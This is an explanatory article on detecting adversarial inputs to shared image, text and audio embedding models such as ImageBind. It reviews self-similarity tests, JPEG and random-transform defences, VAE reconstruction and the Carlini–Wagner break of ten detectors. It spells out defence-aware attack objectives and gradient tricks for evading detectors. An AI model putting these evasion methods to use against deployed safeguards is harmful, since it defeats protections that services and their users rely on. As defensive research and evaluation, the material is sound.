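# Detecting adversarial inputs when the attacker knows the detector: why similarity checks fail, and what high-dimensional statistics or enforced embedding geometry would have to show

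## Shared embeddings, altered inputs and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph or sound recording, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it. One defence leaves the model unchanged and puts a detector in front of it, a program that rejects inputs that look altered. Such detectors often do well in their inventors' tests but fail against an attacker who takes the detector into account when altering the input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this approach to get past all ten detectors they examined. It is still unknown whether any detector can withstand such an attacker. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, raised this question for models that place pictures, text and sound in one common space, and suggested trying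 high-dimensional statistics and an enforced geometry for each kind of input.

### How pictures, words and sounds come to share a space

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. ImageBind, a set of encoders from Meta, produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers, according to *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). It accepts six kinds of input, or modalities: images, text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) gave each modality its own encoder. The system converts a two-second audio clip into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time, which the audio encoder processes much as the image encoder processes a photograph. The last step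 in every encoder converts its output to the shared embedding size and scales the vector to length 1.

To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, one usually takes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

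So far nothing makes a photograph of a dog land anywhere near the word "dog". Training has to bring that about. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, OpenAI's paired image and text encoders, on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. At each step the training program takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of the $N$ real pairs rise and those of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairings fall. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, the wrong pairings number more than a billion. This is contrastive training. ImageBind uses the same kind of loss, which for an image with embedding $q_i$ and its true partner $k_i$ reads

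$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

where the $k_j$ are the other items in the batch and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply differences count.

The formula affects whether similarity can be used to test if an input is genuine, because the loss depends only on how far the true partner's similarity exceeds the others. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. CLIP's training let the factor $1/\tau$ grow as large as 100, and at that value a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity gives the true text $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of a wrong one. A photograph and its caption can therefore have a similarity well below 1 after training, which may leave plenty of room for an altered image to be closer to the caption than any genuine photograph is.

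Once the encoders are trained, they can be used to classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. A program embeds one short text per class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and gives a new picture the label whose text has the nearest embedding. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 was trained. Retrieval works the same way, except that the program compares the query with a stored collection and returns the nearest item. The method can work even for two modalities that were never paired in training. ImageBind was trained on sounds paired with images, and images paired with text, but not on sounds paired with text. Yet when Girdhar and colleagues used it to sort sound clips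 into 50 classes by the nearest class name, it was right 66.9% of the time, against under 3% for guessing.

All of these uses depend only on the vector. If someone shifts a photograph's embedding close to the embedding of the text "a photo of a wolf", the classifier, the search tool and any other software that reads the embedding will treat the photograph as a photo of a wolf.

### Small changes with large effects

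Carlini and Wagner start with a natural input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. They call an altered input $x'$ an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ but the classifier gives it a different label, and a targeted adversarial example if the attacker also chose that label in advance.

"Close" needs a number. The common choice is to cap the change to any single pixel or audio value, and the cap is the perturbation bound, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon):

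$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon=8/255$ lets an attacker change every value by up to 8. Some studies instead limit the overall Euclidean distance or the number of pixels that change.

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show how an attacker finds the change. Suppose a model computes

$$f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.6$$

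and answers "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" otherwise. The picture $(0.5,\,0.5)$ gives −0.1, so the answer is "cat". The gradient of $f$ lists how fast the result rises as each pixel value rises, and here it is $(2,1)$. Both entries are positive, so an attacker who wants "dog" should raise both pixels as far as the bound permits. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ that leads to $(0.6,\,0.6)$, where $f$ is +0.2 and the answer is "dog".

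One step is enough here because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network it changes from point to point, so the standard method is projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction given by the gradient, pulls any value that has gone past $\varepsilon$ back to the limit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not find much better solutions. This evidence is about ordinary classification losses and may not carry over to a loss that also includes a detector.

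The two-pixel example, in which the score moved by $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$, understates the problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that for a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon mn$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same size. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. At the same average weight, the same $\varepsilon$ moves its score 1,536 times as far as in the two-pixel example. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a large bound that still leaves the digits legible, the error rate was 99%.

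### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who has the model can easily compute the gradient. This is called white-box access, and anyone with a suitable computer has it for openly released encoders like ImageBind.

An attacker without access to the model can craft adversarial inputs on a substitute and try them on the target. Carlini and Wagner note that an adversarial example for one model frequently fools another with a different design and different training data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; originally from 2013) describes an attacker who gathers data similar to the target's, sends it to the target, and trains a substitute to imitate the target using the labels it returns.

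An attacker who can only send queries works without gradients. This attacker alters the input, looks at the answer, keeps the alterations that help and tries again. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge of the system, whether or not they can query it, and regards black-box attacks as the most practical. NIST's reason for studying white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

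An attacker may know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a detector is in use. Carlini and Wagner therefore distinguish three kinds of attacker by what they know about the detector. The first is unaware of it, the second knows it down to its parameters, and the third knows how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector itself.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

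A detector computes an anomaly score $a(x)$ for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose the two values in clean two-pixel pictures sum to roughly 1. Then $a(x)=|x_1+x_2-1|$ is a sensible anomaly score. With $t=0.04$, the original picture $(0.5,\,0.5)$ scores 0 and passes, while the altered one at $(0.6,\,0.6)$ scores 0.2 and is rejected.

Real scores overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Here are invented counts for some other detector, which someone has tried on 1,000 clean and 100 adversarial inputs:

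| Anomaly score | Clean inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | 900 | 20 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 90 | 30 |
| above 0.6 | 10 | 50 |

A threshold of 0.6 gives a true positive rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%. Lowering it to 0.3 catches 80% of the attacks but rejects 10% of the clean inputs. Even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. At the 0.6 threshold, a service that receives a million clean inputs and 100 adversarial ones a day would raise 10,000 false alarms and catch 50 attacks, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real. NIST lists the need for very low false positive and false negative rates among the difficulties of anomaly detection in cybersecurity.

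A detector's accuracy alone doesn't show how often it rejects clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a clean input, or worthless if it rejects many. They ask for at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, shows how much results can depend on the rejection threshold. It reports robust accuracy, a measure of how well the classifier and detector together withstand an attack. Under attack on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, robust accuracy was 80.77% with the threshold set to reject half of all clean images, but 33.70% with it set to reject 5%. The lower figure is more informative, because few people would run a service that rejects half of its clean inputs.

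The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC for the table is about 0.87. The AUC is useful for comparing anomaly scores before anyone has picked a threshold, but much of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use.

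### Optimising against the model and the detector together

A detection rate is always a rate against some particular attack, and what decides its meaning is whether the attacker optimised only against the model or against the model and the detector together. In the two-pixel example the attacker who ignores the detector ends up at $(0.6,\,0.6)$ and gets caught. A defence-aware attacker looks for an input that misleads the model, keeps the anomaly score below the threshold and stays within $\varepsilon$. As one objective:

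$$\min_{x'}\; L(x',y)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;a(x')-t\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y$. The next term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes only scores above the threshold. If both terms have usable gradients, the attacker can run the same projected search as before.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two-pixel attacker can choose $(0.6,\,0.43)$. There $f$ is +0.03, so the model answers "dog", and the anomaly score is 0.03, so the detector accepts the input. The attacker gives up most of the margin but still succeeds. The detector does limit the attack, because no input it accepts can push $f$ above $\varepsilon+t-0.1$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that ceiling is −0.01 and every attack fails, although $(0.55,\,0.55)$ would have fooled the model without the detector. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the only safe threshold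 is $t=0$, which rejects every clean picture whose values do not add up to exactly 1.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) states the defender's hope that inputs fooling both the classifier and the detector form a small subset of those that fool the classifier. In the toy case, this subset is empty at one bound and non-empty at the other. Even a small subset offers little protection if an attacker can reach it by following the gradient, and the figures from the earlier test don't measure how the detector performs against such an attacker. If the attacker reworked the 100 adversarial inputs in the table so that they all scored below 0.3, the true positive rate would drop to zero at either threshold and the AUC would drop to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

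Combined objectives are older than most of the detectors they defeat. The attack by Biggio and colleagues lowered the classifier's "malicious" score while keeping the altered input near known legitimate examples and within a maximum distance of its starting point. They added the term for legitimate examples because a search that strays far from real data can stall where the classifier's output is unreliable, but the term also pulls the altered input towards what an anomaly detector would accept.

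A good attack objective has to target the score that the defender actually uses. *A Few Large Shifts* shows how much this matters for a detector that combines two scores. When the defender used only one of them, at a false positive rate of 50%, robust accuracy was 46.48% against an attacker who had optimised against that score and 64.49% against one who had optimised against the other. Carlini and Wagner add that the most obvious choice of loss often makes a detector look considerably stronger than it is. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the detector works or that the tester chose a poor objective.

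## Comparing an input with altered copies of itself

Compressing, slightly blurring or mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, and a good encoder gives all these versions nearly the same embedding. An adversarial example's embedding changes more easily, because it depends on exact pixel values that the attacker has tuned. A detector can therefore alter each input, embed both versions and reject the input if the embeddings differ too much. Tests that add noise to a classifier's input use the same idea. Zhang and colleagues tried the comparison on their own attack against shared embeddings. The comparison separated clean images from adversarial ones very well until they changed the attack.

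Their attack produces what they call adversarial illusions, which are images or sounds whose embeddings the attacker has moved close to a chosen target in another modality, such as a sentence, although people still see or hear the original. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, and organic alignment is the alignment of inputs that share a meaning. Organic alignment is low, averaging 0.288 between photographs and their correct labels on ImageBind. Photographs with a randomly chosen wrong label start at 0.089, but a perturbation of at most 1/255 per colour value raises that to 0.574, and one of at most 16/255 raises it to 0.955. AudioCLIP, another open set of encoders for images, text and sound, has an organic alignment of 0.145, and illusions at 16/255 reach 0.784. At that bound, zero-shot classification gave every illusion the attacker's label on both systems.

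For an encoder $E$ and an alteration $T$, the anomaly score is

$$a(x)=1-\cos\bigl(E(x),\,E(T(x))\bigr)$$

The cosine in this formula is the input's self-similarity, and the detector rejects inputs whose self-similarity is too low. Zhang and colleagues measured it for 100 ImageNet images under six alterations: JPEG compression, blurring, a random shift or rotation, colour change, mirroring and perspective change. On ImageBind, self-similarity averaged 0.8828 for clean images and 0.3725 for illusions made from them. On AudioCLIP, the averages were 0.8937 and 0.3284.

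A second group, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), later found an even wider gap on ImageBind. In *Breaking the Illusion*, they measured self-similarity under the same six kinds of alteration, and their figures average about 0.84 for clean images and 0.19 for illusions. The effect seems reliable when the attacker doesn't try to evade the test.

### Why compression removes an illusion

JPEG compression is the clearest example of why altering an adversarial input can stop it from fooling a model, and of how an attacker can prevent this. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes how a JPEG program separates brightness from colour, cuts the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and converts each block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The program then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds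 the result to a whole number. It uses larger steps for fine patterns because people hardly notice when fine detail is lost.

Suppose a fine pattern has strength 42 and a step size of 20. The program stores 2, and the pattern has strength 40 in the reopened picture. If an attacker raises the original strength to 47, the program still stores 2, so the change is lost. For a smooth pattern with a step size of 5, the same change raises the stored number from 8 to 9 and the restored strength from 40 to 45, so the change survives.

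Researchers proposed compression as a remedy early on. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that it often reversed the effect of small perturbations but failed as they grew. *Feature Distillation* (2018) adapted JPEG to neural networks. *Shield* (2018) picked one of four compression qualities at random for each block. It also suggested that the defence might hold against an informed attacker because rounding makes compression hard to optimise against. A rounded number stays constant as its input rises and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no information about which way to change the input.

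Compressing every image before embedding it works well against ordinary illusions. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP.

An attacker can easily get around the missing gradient by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves almost the same. Another method rounds as usual when computing the output but computes the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this second method to protect people's photographs, altering them so that others can't use them to train a deepfake generator. Once the optimiser can account for compression, it shifts the perturbation from fine patterns to the smooth and medium-scale ones that compression preserves.

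### Illusions that survive compression

Zhang and colleagues optimised new illusions through a smooth approximation of JPEG compression. With compression in place, these illusions succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

Making an illusion resistant to JPEG compression lowers its alignment with the target. On ImageBind, when inputs were not compressed, ordinary illusions had an average alignment of 0.768 and always succeeded, whereas JPEG-resistant ones had 0.362 and succeeded 72% of the time. (Both kinds come from a short optimisation, which is why 0.768 is below the 0.955 of the main experiment.) On AudioCLIP, alignment fell from 0.505 to 0.235, but success fell only to 98%. Lower alignment doesn't necessarily make an illusion fail, because a classifier picks the nearest label, however distant it is. Even 0.362 is above the organic average of 0.288, and an attack that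 used only queries succeeded 98% of the time at 0.261. Lower alignment also makes an illusion harder to detect by looking for implausibly close matches.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the JPEG-resistant illusions through all six alterations. Average self-similarity rose to 0.7805 on ImageBind and 0.6779 on AudioCLIP, although the attacker had prepared for only one of the six.

Part of the reason is probably that the alterations share some effects. Blurring and compression both remove fine detail, and rotating a picture or changing its perspective blends neighbouring pixels. A perturbation made of smooth patterns should withstand all of these. But mirroring keeps every detail, and the self-similarity of illusions on ImageBind under mirroring still rose from 0.40 to 0.87.

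*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) gives a more general explanation. It treats a network that receives altered inputs as a large collection of networks with the same weights, one for each possible alteration. An attack optimised against some of these networks may then transfer to others, as adversarial examples often do between separately trained models.

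The weaker alignment may also account for some of the rise. A JPEG-resistant illusion may have moved less far from the original photograph's embedding, so its self-similarity would stay fairly high even if an alteration undid the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues report alignment with the target after compression but not after the other five alterations, so we can't tell from their figures whether an illusion survived mirroring or was undone but hadn't moved far in the first place. The distinction hardly matters for a detector that only accepts or rejects, but it matters a great deal for a defence that passes the altered copy to the next program.

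An adversarial image that resists JPEG compression at one quality setting does not always resist it at another. According to *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), an image optimised for quality 50 will fail at quality 75. According to the same paper, restricting the perturbation to smooth patterns avoids this problem but sometimes weakens the attack.

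### How many illusions the test would still catch

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack defeats the test, because the self-similarities of JPEG-resistant illusions overlap with those of clean images. They don't give detection rates, so the rates below are estimates from their reported means and standard deviations, assuming that self-similarities follow a normal distribution.

On ImageBind the printed deviations are 0.07 for clean images, 0.14 for ordinary illusions and 0.09 for JPEG-resistant ones. A detector that may reject 5% of clean images has to put its threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the clean average. With $\Phi$ for the share of a normal distribution below a given number of deviations from its mean, the threshold and the share of JPEG-resistant illusions that fall below it are

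$$t=0.8828-1.645\times0.07\approx0.768,\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.768-0.7805}{0.09}\right)\approx0.44$$

On ImageBind, the detector would catch about 99.8% of ordinary illusions but only 44% of JPEG-resistant ones. On AudioCLIP, it would still catch about 86% of the JPEG-resistant ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, detection of JPEG-resistant illusions would fall to about 25% on ImageBind and 76% on AudioCLIP. It is therefore fair to say that these illusions defeat the detector on ImageBind, but not on AudioCLIP.

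An illusion that passes the detector must also fool the classifier. On ImageBind, 56% of illusions would pass at a 5% false positive rate and 72% fool the classifier, so between 28% and 56% do both. On AudioCLIP, between 12% and 14% do both. Without a detector, ordinary illusions succeeded every time.

The same calculation for each alteration on its own gives very uneven results on ImageBind:

| Alteration | Clean images | Ordinary illusions | JPEG-resistant illusions | JPEG-resistant illusions caught at 5% false positives (estimate) |
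|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.878 | 0.226 | 0.730 | 85% |
| Blurring | 0.749 | 0.211 | 0.645 | 31% |
| Random shift or rotation | 0.870 | 0.256 | 0.743 | 62% |
| Change of colours | 0.890 | 0.499 | 0.825 | 31% |
| Mirroring | 0.971 | 0.401 | 0.867 | 62% |
| Change of perspective | 0.938 | 0.644 | 0.874 | 37% |

Compression detects illusions best when they were built to survive it. The attacker optimised the compressed copy to be close to the target, but did not require the compressed and uncompressed versions to be close to each other, which is what the detector measures.

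The estimate that 44% of the JPEG-resistant illusions on ImageBind would be caught is probably towards the low end. The deviation printed for each overall average is close to the mean of the deviations for the six individual alterations. Averaging the six self-similarities for each image would give a smaller spread, unless all six rise and fall together. If they varied independently, the detector would catch about 92% of these illusions. The estimates also assume a normal distribution, which fits mirroring poorly because clean images average 0.97 and no similarity can exceed 1.

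Under the change of perspective, ordinary illusions average 0.644 with a standard deviation of 0.38. One would expect such figures if the program had left about half the images unchanged, as a common software version of this alteration does by default. Akbarian and colleagues found an average of only 0.16 for the same kind of alteration, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A defender who always applied the change would probably do better than the table suggests.

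All the same, a high detection rate in this table wouldn't show that the test is robust, because the attacker never optimised against the anomaly score. A fully defence-aware attacker would minimise a combined objective, which for this test is

$$1-\cos\bigl(E(x'),E(y)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;t-\cos\bigl(E(x'),E(T(x'))\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

within the perturbation bound. Here $y$ is the target, $t$ is the lowest self-similarity that the detector accepts, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is an average over the alterations in use. Every alteration in the table either has a gradient or allows a good approximation of one. Zhang and colleagues did not run this attack, so their results give a lower limit on what an attacker can do. The 86% on AudioCLIP could fall a long way.

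### Choosing the alterations at random

A defender can choose alterations at random so that the attacker can't know which ones to prepare for, but attacks optimised to work under many alterations at once have broken classifiers defended this way. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) summarises this earlier work, in which random alterations made classifiers look robust mainly by hiding useful gradients.

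Sitawarin and colleagues examined the most elaborate defence of this kind, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random series of alterations to an image before classifying it. Its inventors had tested it with an attack that trains a small neural network to imitate each alteration and uses that network's gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and found that this attack left an accuracy of 52%. Computing the gradient as if the alterations did nothing was cruder but reduced accuracy to 36%, and using the exact gradient wherever one exists reduced it to 25%. The original attack was weaker because the networks imitated the alterations badly. The small network could not learn to crop an image, for example, because each of its output pixels depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away.

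They then built the best defence of this type they could from 33 alterations, using an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly each was applied. It classified 89.04% of clean Imagenette images correctly. Accuracy was 70.79% under the standard attack on random defences, which averages the gradient over several random draws, and 85.46% under AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.34% with the same perturbation bound.

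All three tests used the same defence, and the results differed because the attacks handled randomness differently. Each random draw of alterations gives a slightly different gradient, and if the gradients vary too much, the search can't keep a consistent direction. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over the draws before computing the loss, chose a loss that made the gradients more consistent, and used an optimiser that builds up momentum from earlier steps. The new optimiser alone would have left accuracy at 23%, and the other changes without momentum would have left it at 51%. Even their attack took more than a thousand steps to level off.

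Randomness helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, where 29.91% accuracy remained after the strongest attack, but a model trained on adversarial examples using Mądry and colleagues' method kept 45.30% without any random alterations. These tests used classifiers, not detectors, so the percentages don't carry over to self-similarity. The lesson about testing still applies, because an attacker who faces randomly chosen alterations has to optimise the same kind of average, and a weak attack could make a poor detector appear excellent.

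### Rebuilding the input with a generative model

Akbarian and colleagues make the altered copy by reconstructing the input instead of applying a simple alteration. They mainly use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a neural network that compresses an image into a short description and generates a new image from it, with some randomness in the process. Because the VAE was trained on ordinary pictures, they hope it will reproduce the dog without the perturbation. They also tried a plain autoencoder, which has no randomness, and a diffusion model, which removes noise from a picture in steps. They used existing models for all three, without further training.

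The defence makes ten reconstructions of every input, runs each through the encoder and the application behind it, and returns the most common answer. It doesn't reject any inputs.

An earlier method, Defense-GAN, replaces each input with a reconstruction from a generative network. Zhang and colleagues were sceptical of it because it works only if the network reproduces everything that later tasks need and an attacker can't fool the network and the encoder together. *Breaking the Illusion* (Findings of CVPR 2026) presents evidence on both conditions.

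On the first, the VAE does well. Before any embedding, an ordinary classifier recognised 84% of the reconstructed clean images, against 85% of the originals. The main test is harder. A program called BindDiffusion generates a new picture from the ImageBind embedding, and a classifier then labels that picture:

| Defence | Clean images: correct label | Illusions: correct label | Illusions: attacker's label |
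|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift or rotation | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| One VAE reconstruction | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten VAE reconstructions and a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |

Ordinary JPEG compression alone was enough to stop the system from returning the attacker's label. The vote also recovers the correct label, about as often as the undefended system does for clean images. The test used illusions released by Zhang and colleagues, who worked with 100 images. If the test's sample was that small, the apparent gain on clean images, from 42% to 46%, may be chance.

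Akbarian and colleagues also report that reconstruction raised the similarity of illusions from 0.11 to 0.82. This must be similarity to the clean image's embedding, not to the correct text label as their introduction says, because untouched images score exactly 1 on the same measure, while even correct labels rarely score far above 0.3 on ImageBind. The increase is good evidence that the VAE brings an illusion's embedding most of the way back to that of the clean image.

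Akbarian and colleagues report that the VAE takes 0.3 seconds, under 2% of the 18 seconds that the rest of the system takes. That figure appears to exclude the time needed for the vote. If the encoder and the application have to process each of the ten reconstructions, most of the work grows tenfold. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as labels. Extra reconstructions brought no significant improvement for generated text, where answers vary freely.

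There is less evidence about an attacker who knows about the reconstruction. The figures in the table come from ready-made illusions, optimised against ImageBind alone, and the paper's discussion of related work describes the setting as one in which the attacker cannot optimise through the reconstruction. However, a separate experiment lets the attacker optimise through the VAE. Each attack has up to 3,000 steps to reach an alignment of 0.8 with the target, which counts as success. Attacks generally succeeded in under 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none succeeded with the VAE in the loop, where most ended with an alignment below 0.19.

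The threshold of 0.8 is strict, since attacks on the undefended system produced the target label at an average alignment of 0.52. But a lower threshold would not have changed much here, because this attack failed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compressed illusions had an average alignment of 0.17 and fooled the classifier only 5% of the time.

It is less clear whether a better attack would fail. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the result partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients. BaRT looked strong for much the same reason until Sitawarin and colleagues improved the optimisation. A VAE is also differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need the approximation that JPEG requires. When such an attack fails on every image, showing that it succeeds at a larger perturbation bound would help rule out a fault in the optimisation. Akbarian and colleagues report one attack through the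 VAE and none through the diffusion model.

The VAE itself may be vulnerable. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) observes that networks for cleaning inputs usually learn to remove ready-made perturbations, and that their designers overlook attacks on the cleaning network. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) say the robustness of VAEs is largely underexplored, and they train one on adversarial examples to make it more robust. A VAE trained this way might suit the defence better than an off-the-shelf one.

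Reconstruction could also serve as the alteration in a detector. According to the supplement to *Breaking the Illusion*, clean images have a self-similarity of 0.93 under VAE reconstruction, with a deviation of 0.02, while illusions have 0.15. The clean-image figure is higher than under any of the six simple alterations. At 5% false positives the threshold would be near 0.90, compared with the 0.77 that the six alterations allowed on ImageBind, so an illusion's embedding would have to change much less to escape detection. The supplement has no figures for illusions optimised to keep their embedding through reconstruction, which are needed to judge whether such a detector would work.

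## Detectors for image classifiers and the attacks that followed

Researchers built detectors for image classifiers years before anyone tried them on shared embeddings. Several times since 2017, someone has found a measurable difference between adversarial and clean images and built a detector on it, and a year or two later someone else has made adversarial images that lack the difference.

### The ten detectors of 2017

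The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined came from seven papers, all published within about a year. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their attack looks for the smallest Euclidean change that produces the attacker's label, rather than working within a fixed bound. A detector can therefore help either by catching altered images or by forcing the attacker to alter them more. With no detector, the average change on MNIST was 2.05.

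Three of the detectors use a network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of patterns ranked by how much the data varies along each. Two compare the distribution of inputs with that of clean images. The last two alter the image or the network and check how the classifier's answer changes.

| What the detector uses | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that includes it |
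|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in a retrained classifier | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; average change 2.26 |
| A separate network that reads the image | 98% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; average change 2.31 |
| A separate network that reads the classifier's inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, at 28% false positives | Succeeds; average change 0.227 instead of 0.169 |
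| Weight on the image's least important components | Works on MNIST, useless on CIFAR-10 | Evades by changing only the main components |
| A classifier that receives only the main components | No figure | Succeeds more easily than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of the inner layers' values | 62% caught on MNIST, at 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Difference between a batch of inputs and a clean batch | No difference found | Not needed |
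| Density of training images nearby, in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST; average change 3.81 |
| Spread of answers when random neurons are off (dropout) | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; average change 3.68 on MNIST |
| The answer after blurring | 80% lose their effect on MNIST | Succeeds with no larger change |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than originally reported even when the attacker ignored them, in large part because the original tests used weak attacks. The detector that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught only 81%, as the table shows, and rejected more than a quarter of clean images.

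Some of the differences were real but had little to do with adversarial examples. Border pixels in MNIST are nearly always exactly zero, so the least important components consist almost entirely of border pixels, and a typical attack disturbs them. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. The density detector also had a problem on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image lay in a denser region than the original, so it looked more normal by this measure.

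To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an eleventh class. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_{10}$ be the classifier's logits, the class scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and let $D(x)$ be positive when the detector rejects $x$. The eleventh score is

$$Z_{11}(x)=\bigl(1+D(x)\bigr)\,\max_{i\le 10}Z_i(x)$$

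As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, $Z_{11}$ exceeds it exactly when the detector rejects the input. Evading both the classifier and the detector then becomes the usual problem of getting one classifier to return a chosen label. The attacker doesn't need the defender's network. For the detector with an extra class, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy on a different half of the data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also worked on the original.

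### Measuring how noise shifts the scores

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, applies the self-similarity test to classifiers. It simplifies the image, for instance by smoothing it or using fewer colour levels, and rejects the input if the classifier's predictions change too much. Its results depended heavily on the attack. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reports that it caught every CIFAR-10 example from an attack that makes the smallest possible change, but only 55% of those from projected gradient descent, with fewer than 5% false positives in both cases. Xu, Evans and Qi tried defence-aware attacks only on MNIST, where some succeeded. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, credits Sharma and Chen with breaking feature squeezing in 2018 using a stronger attack.

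Roth and colleagues used random noise instead of squeezing. An adversarial image is very close to its original. On CIFAR-10, the distance between them was typically about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. Noise that disrupts part of the perturbation should therefore move the scores back towards the original class. Noise alone seldom restored the correct label, so they measured the shift in the scores.

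Suppose the classifier answers $y$ for an input $x$. For every other class $i$, let $m_i(x)=Z_y(x)-Z_i(x)$ be the lead of the answer over that class. The anomaly score is the part of the lead that noise removes on average:

$$a_i(x)=m_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[m_i(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

where $\delta$ is random noise. The detector standardises this number by its mean and spread on clean images, separately for each pair of classes, and rejects the input if any $a_i$ exceeds its threshold.

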